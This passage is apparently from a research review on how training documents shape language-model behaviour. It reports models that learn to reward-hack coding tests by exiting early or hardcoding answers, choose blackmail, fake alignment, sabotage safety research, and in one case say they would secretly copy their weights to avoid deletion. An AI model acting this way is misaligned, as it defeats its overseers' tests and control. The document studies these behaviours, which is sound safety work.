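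The two studies agree on one odd result. After post-training, the model that Tice and colleagues had trained throughout on documents about misaligned AIs chose fewer misaligned actions than the model trained without them. Both teams suggest that training on documents about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away later. However, when Tice and colleagues added the documents late in training, some of the harm remained after post-training.

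### A model that approves of cheating

Tice and colleagues also found that documents about good AIs did not protect a model from **emergent misalignment**, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* tests a more direct protection, using documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour.

The documents describe a future in which researchers have come to value AI systems that find loopholes. In one, a magazine article dated 2035, the idea comes from decades of work in many fields, and an invented book called *The Cooperative Debugging Paradigm* later sums up its history. After training on the documents, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct expressed this belief far more often than before on every test, even when told to doubt its training and after arguing with another model. It also approved of its own cheating more than the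 original model did when researchers showed it answers in which it had cheated and asked, for example, whether its creators would be proud of them.

Next, the researchers trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct program fails these tests, but the model can pass them by ending the program before they run or by writing the expected answers into its code. The system prompt described both tricks. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

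The researchers measured misalignment by averaging ten scores. Eight came from conversations that another model steered toward opportunities for bad behaviour. The other two came from scenarios in which the tested model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

The model that had read the documents became *more* misaligned than an ordinary Llama that had learned the same tricks. Its four training runs ended with scores between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs with ordinary Llama.

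Part of this difference was there before the model learned to cheat. On the monitoring scenario, the documents alone raised the misalignment rate from about 0 to about 0.9. The researchers are not sure why, and mixing in more ordinary text did not help. Without that scenario, the two models started out much closer:

| Misalignment score without the monitoring scenario | Before learning to cheat | After |
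|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

Learning to cheat increased misalignment about four times as much in the model trained to approve of cheating. When the researchers trained that model on problems without the loopholes, its misalignment score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from the cheating.

A prompt with the same message worked much better. The researchers trained ordinary Llama with a system prompt saying either that its only goal was to pass the grading script or that cheating was helpful and aligned in this case. It learned to cheat, but ended up about as misaligned as models that had never learned to. These prompts also helped the model trained on the documents, although one was unreliable. *Shallow Beliefs* notes that a separate study of other models found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

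The prompt may work better than the documents because it is in the model's context every time training rewards a cheating answer. The model has to recall a belief learned from documents without a reminder, and Apollo's researchers found that it often doesn't recall implanted facts during coding tasks. The Llama experiment used the document tag and web text, which make this problem worse. *Shallow Beliefs* doesn't test this explanation, and the explanation wouldn't account for why the documents did harm.

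The paper suggests that the model already associates cheating with misalignment, and that the documents could not override that link and may even have strengthened it. To test part of this explanation, the researchers wrote 19,000 documents that link reward hacking to a new trait, saying that AIs that exploit loopholes also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. They trained Llama on these documents and then taught it to cheat, after which it gave consequentialist reasons for its answers to ethical questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had much effect alone.

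Documents can therefore steer what a model learns from later reinforcement learning, at least when they create a new association. The partial success of O'Brien and colleagues fits this account, because they tied bad behaviour to an invented token that previously meant nothing to the model. But their study also used a different model and more text, and *Shallow Beliefs* covers only one model and one set of coding problems. Its comparison doesn't show whether the result depends on the association being new or on some other difference between the two sets of documents.

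Many of its belief tests also ask about the invented history. One asks whether a professional body has published a standard for testing AI specifications, and another asks which certificates would help an engineer's career. A model can accept that such standards exist without changing how it interprets its own cheating. The questions about the model's own answers are more relevant, but a model could approve of an answer and still become misaligned by learning from it.

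### Further from the subject of the documents

Even without later training, the effect of documents can be limited to their own subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, compares training on documents with training on conversations. The researchers trained some models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy or unnecessary medical diagnoses. The models' attitudes changed on questions directly about these subjects, but not on loosely related questions, and their behaviour on other tasks didn't change.

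Other models were trained on conversations in which a speaker expressed liberal or conservative views. The effect on their answers also weakened as the questions moved from politics to broader views of the world. However, their behaviour did change on a separate task that measured gender bias. The researchers conclude that training on stated preferences affects later actions more readily than training on facts. The training data for the two groups of models differed in subject as well as format, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of using documents.

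*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives another example of training that changes behaviour. Researchers trained models to respond as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, with reactions that expressed either a negative belief or its positive counterpart. The models still chose the trained belief when a standard assistant prompt replaced this setting. On unrelated tasks, models with a negative belief were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely to stop after being told that an answer was wrong. This training may affect behaviour more easily because it shows how a speaker reacts, which an article about factory farming does not.

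The cue that makes a model recall a fact can also be very narrow. In *learning new facts can change llm behaviour*, the author trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented research group. According to the documents, the group concludes in 2027 that some advanced AI models count as moral persons, with interests that others must respect. The trained model scored highly on Slocum and colleagues' belief tests.

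The author then had another model question the fine-tuned model in seven scenarios. In a conversation about the welfare of AI systems, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person, although the invented finding covered only 11 other models. In one run, it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including a planned shutdown and a choice between helping a human and helping an AI, it behaved much like the original model. In the seventh scenario, it made up tool calls, so the result was hard to interpret. Each scenario had at most five runs per model.

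Outside these audits, the author noticed that the trained model rarely mentioned the subject unless it was given something associated with the invented report, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon". This is surprising because the author had added no ordinary web text to the training data, and leaving it out usually makes a model mention a fact more readily.

Answers to a set of 50 short questions suggest a possible cause. The questions concern an AI that steals from its user and says it deserves the money because it has been doing degrading work without pay. Qwen almost never sided with the AI before training, but did so in 38% of its answers afterwards. The original model sided with the AI even more often when its prompt included the universe context. This suggests that Qwen could connect the finding to the theft when the text was in its prompt, and that the trained model may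 not have recalled the finding when answering. The prompt could also have made Qwen more likely to side with the AI by drawing attention to the subject, whether or not the model used the finding.

### Behaviour that appears only later

Documents that do not change a model's behaviour at first may still do so after more training. *Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows this with invented characters that each have two unrelated habits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. The researchers trained two small open models on 1,000 documents about such a character, mixed with web text. Afterwards, the models did not discourage friendships at all.

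The researchers then trained the models on chats in which the assistant explains science like a rubber duck. These chats never mention friendship, but the models began telling users to let their friendships fade. Across three characters and both models, the models showed the habit left out of the chats in 23% to 93% of answers to questions about its subject. Models trained on the chats but not the documents never showed it.

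Chats about a different habit had little effect. For example, after chats in which the assistant explains science in another style, the model discouraged friendships in at most 4% of its answers. The chats therefore had to match something the documents said about Ducky. Without more training, a system prompt asking for the rubber-duck style was enough to make the model discourage friendships in 45% of its answers.

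The links can also go through a second character. The researchers added documents about someone who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. No document connected whisky with rubber ducks, but after training on the rubber-duck chats, one of the models recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to the relevant questions. Reading the documents one by one would not reveal the source of this behaviour.

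These results make it harder to interpret a test that finds no effect. A developer who tested the model right after training it on the documents would find nothing wrong, although the documents had already changed how it would respond to later training.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model act on what it has read. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking and then on coding tasks with loopholes. According to *Shallow Beliefs*, they chose a mix in which only 1% of the documents described reward hacking, because training on that mix did not make the model more misaligned. Once reinforcement learning had taught the models to exploit the loopholes, they also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

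In this case, later training directly favoured what the documents described, because the tricks earned reward. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* also sped up this learning. Nearly every run that started from the model trained on them learned to cheat within 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than runs that started from ordinary Llama, even though the system prompt had told both models about the tricks.

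### What a correlation between recall and behaviour can show

One way to study the link between what a model knows and what it does is to test many versions of it and see whether those with better recall also show more of the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that those that recalled more of the constitution blackmailed less. The usual measure of such a relationship is Pearson's correlation coefficient,

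r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

where xᵢ is the recall of version i, yᵢ is how often it shows the behaviour, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The coefficient is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 if they lie on a falling one. It doesn't depend on how steep the line is. The following numbers are invented to show why this matters.

| Invented checkpoint | Recall | Behaviour in model A | Behaviour in model B |
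|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2% | 10% |
| 2 | 40% | 0.6% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.8% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 1.3% | 65% |
| 5 | 95% | 1.6% | 80% |

The correlation is 0.99 for both models because each of model B's rates is exactly 50 times model A's. By the last checkpoint, model B usually acts on the fact, while model A almost never does. The best-fitting line for model A predicts that even perfect recall would produce the behaviour only 1.7% of the time. Reports of a high correlation therefore need to include the rates. Measuring rates as low as model A's also takes thousands of responses, because the behaviour would usually appear at most twice in 100.

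The coefficient doesn't show that recall causes the behaviour, either. As in the comparison of Claude models, more training text could separately improve recall and change behaviour. A model that recalls the fact when asked may also not recall it when producing the responses that show the behaviour.

A low correlation can also mislead. The o3 checkpoints that Højmark and colleagues tested almost always recalled what the grader prefers, so their recall varied too little to correlate strongly with their behaviour. But a model still has to know what the grader prefers before it can aim for it, so recall can be necessary for a behaviour without being enough to produce it. The grafted Llama model of Nutter and colleagues believed the documents but showed little of the habit, and Google DeepMind saw recall improve before behaviour did in Gemini 3 Flash.

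A short search found no published correlation coefficient between recall and behaviour for SDF models. Sutradhar and Roger report coefficients for signs of disbelief in a model's activations, not for recall. *Shallow Beliefs* quotes a correlation of 0.89 between exploiting loopholes and consequentialist reasoning, but this is an invented figure from one of the training documents.

Experiments that change one thing at a time can help show why a model doesn't act on a fact it can recall. If a reminder of the fact makes the model act on it, the fact probably wasn't coming to mind before. If the reminder makes no difference, the model may treat the fact as irrelevant or give more weight to something else. Baines and colleagues found signs of such weighing when they varied the cost of following their charter. A model trained only on examples that fit both the charter and profit kept following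 the charter as the cost rose. When 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter much less often as the cost rose.
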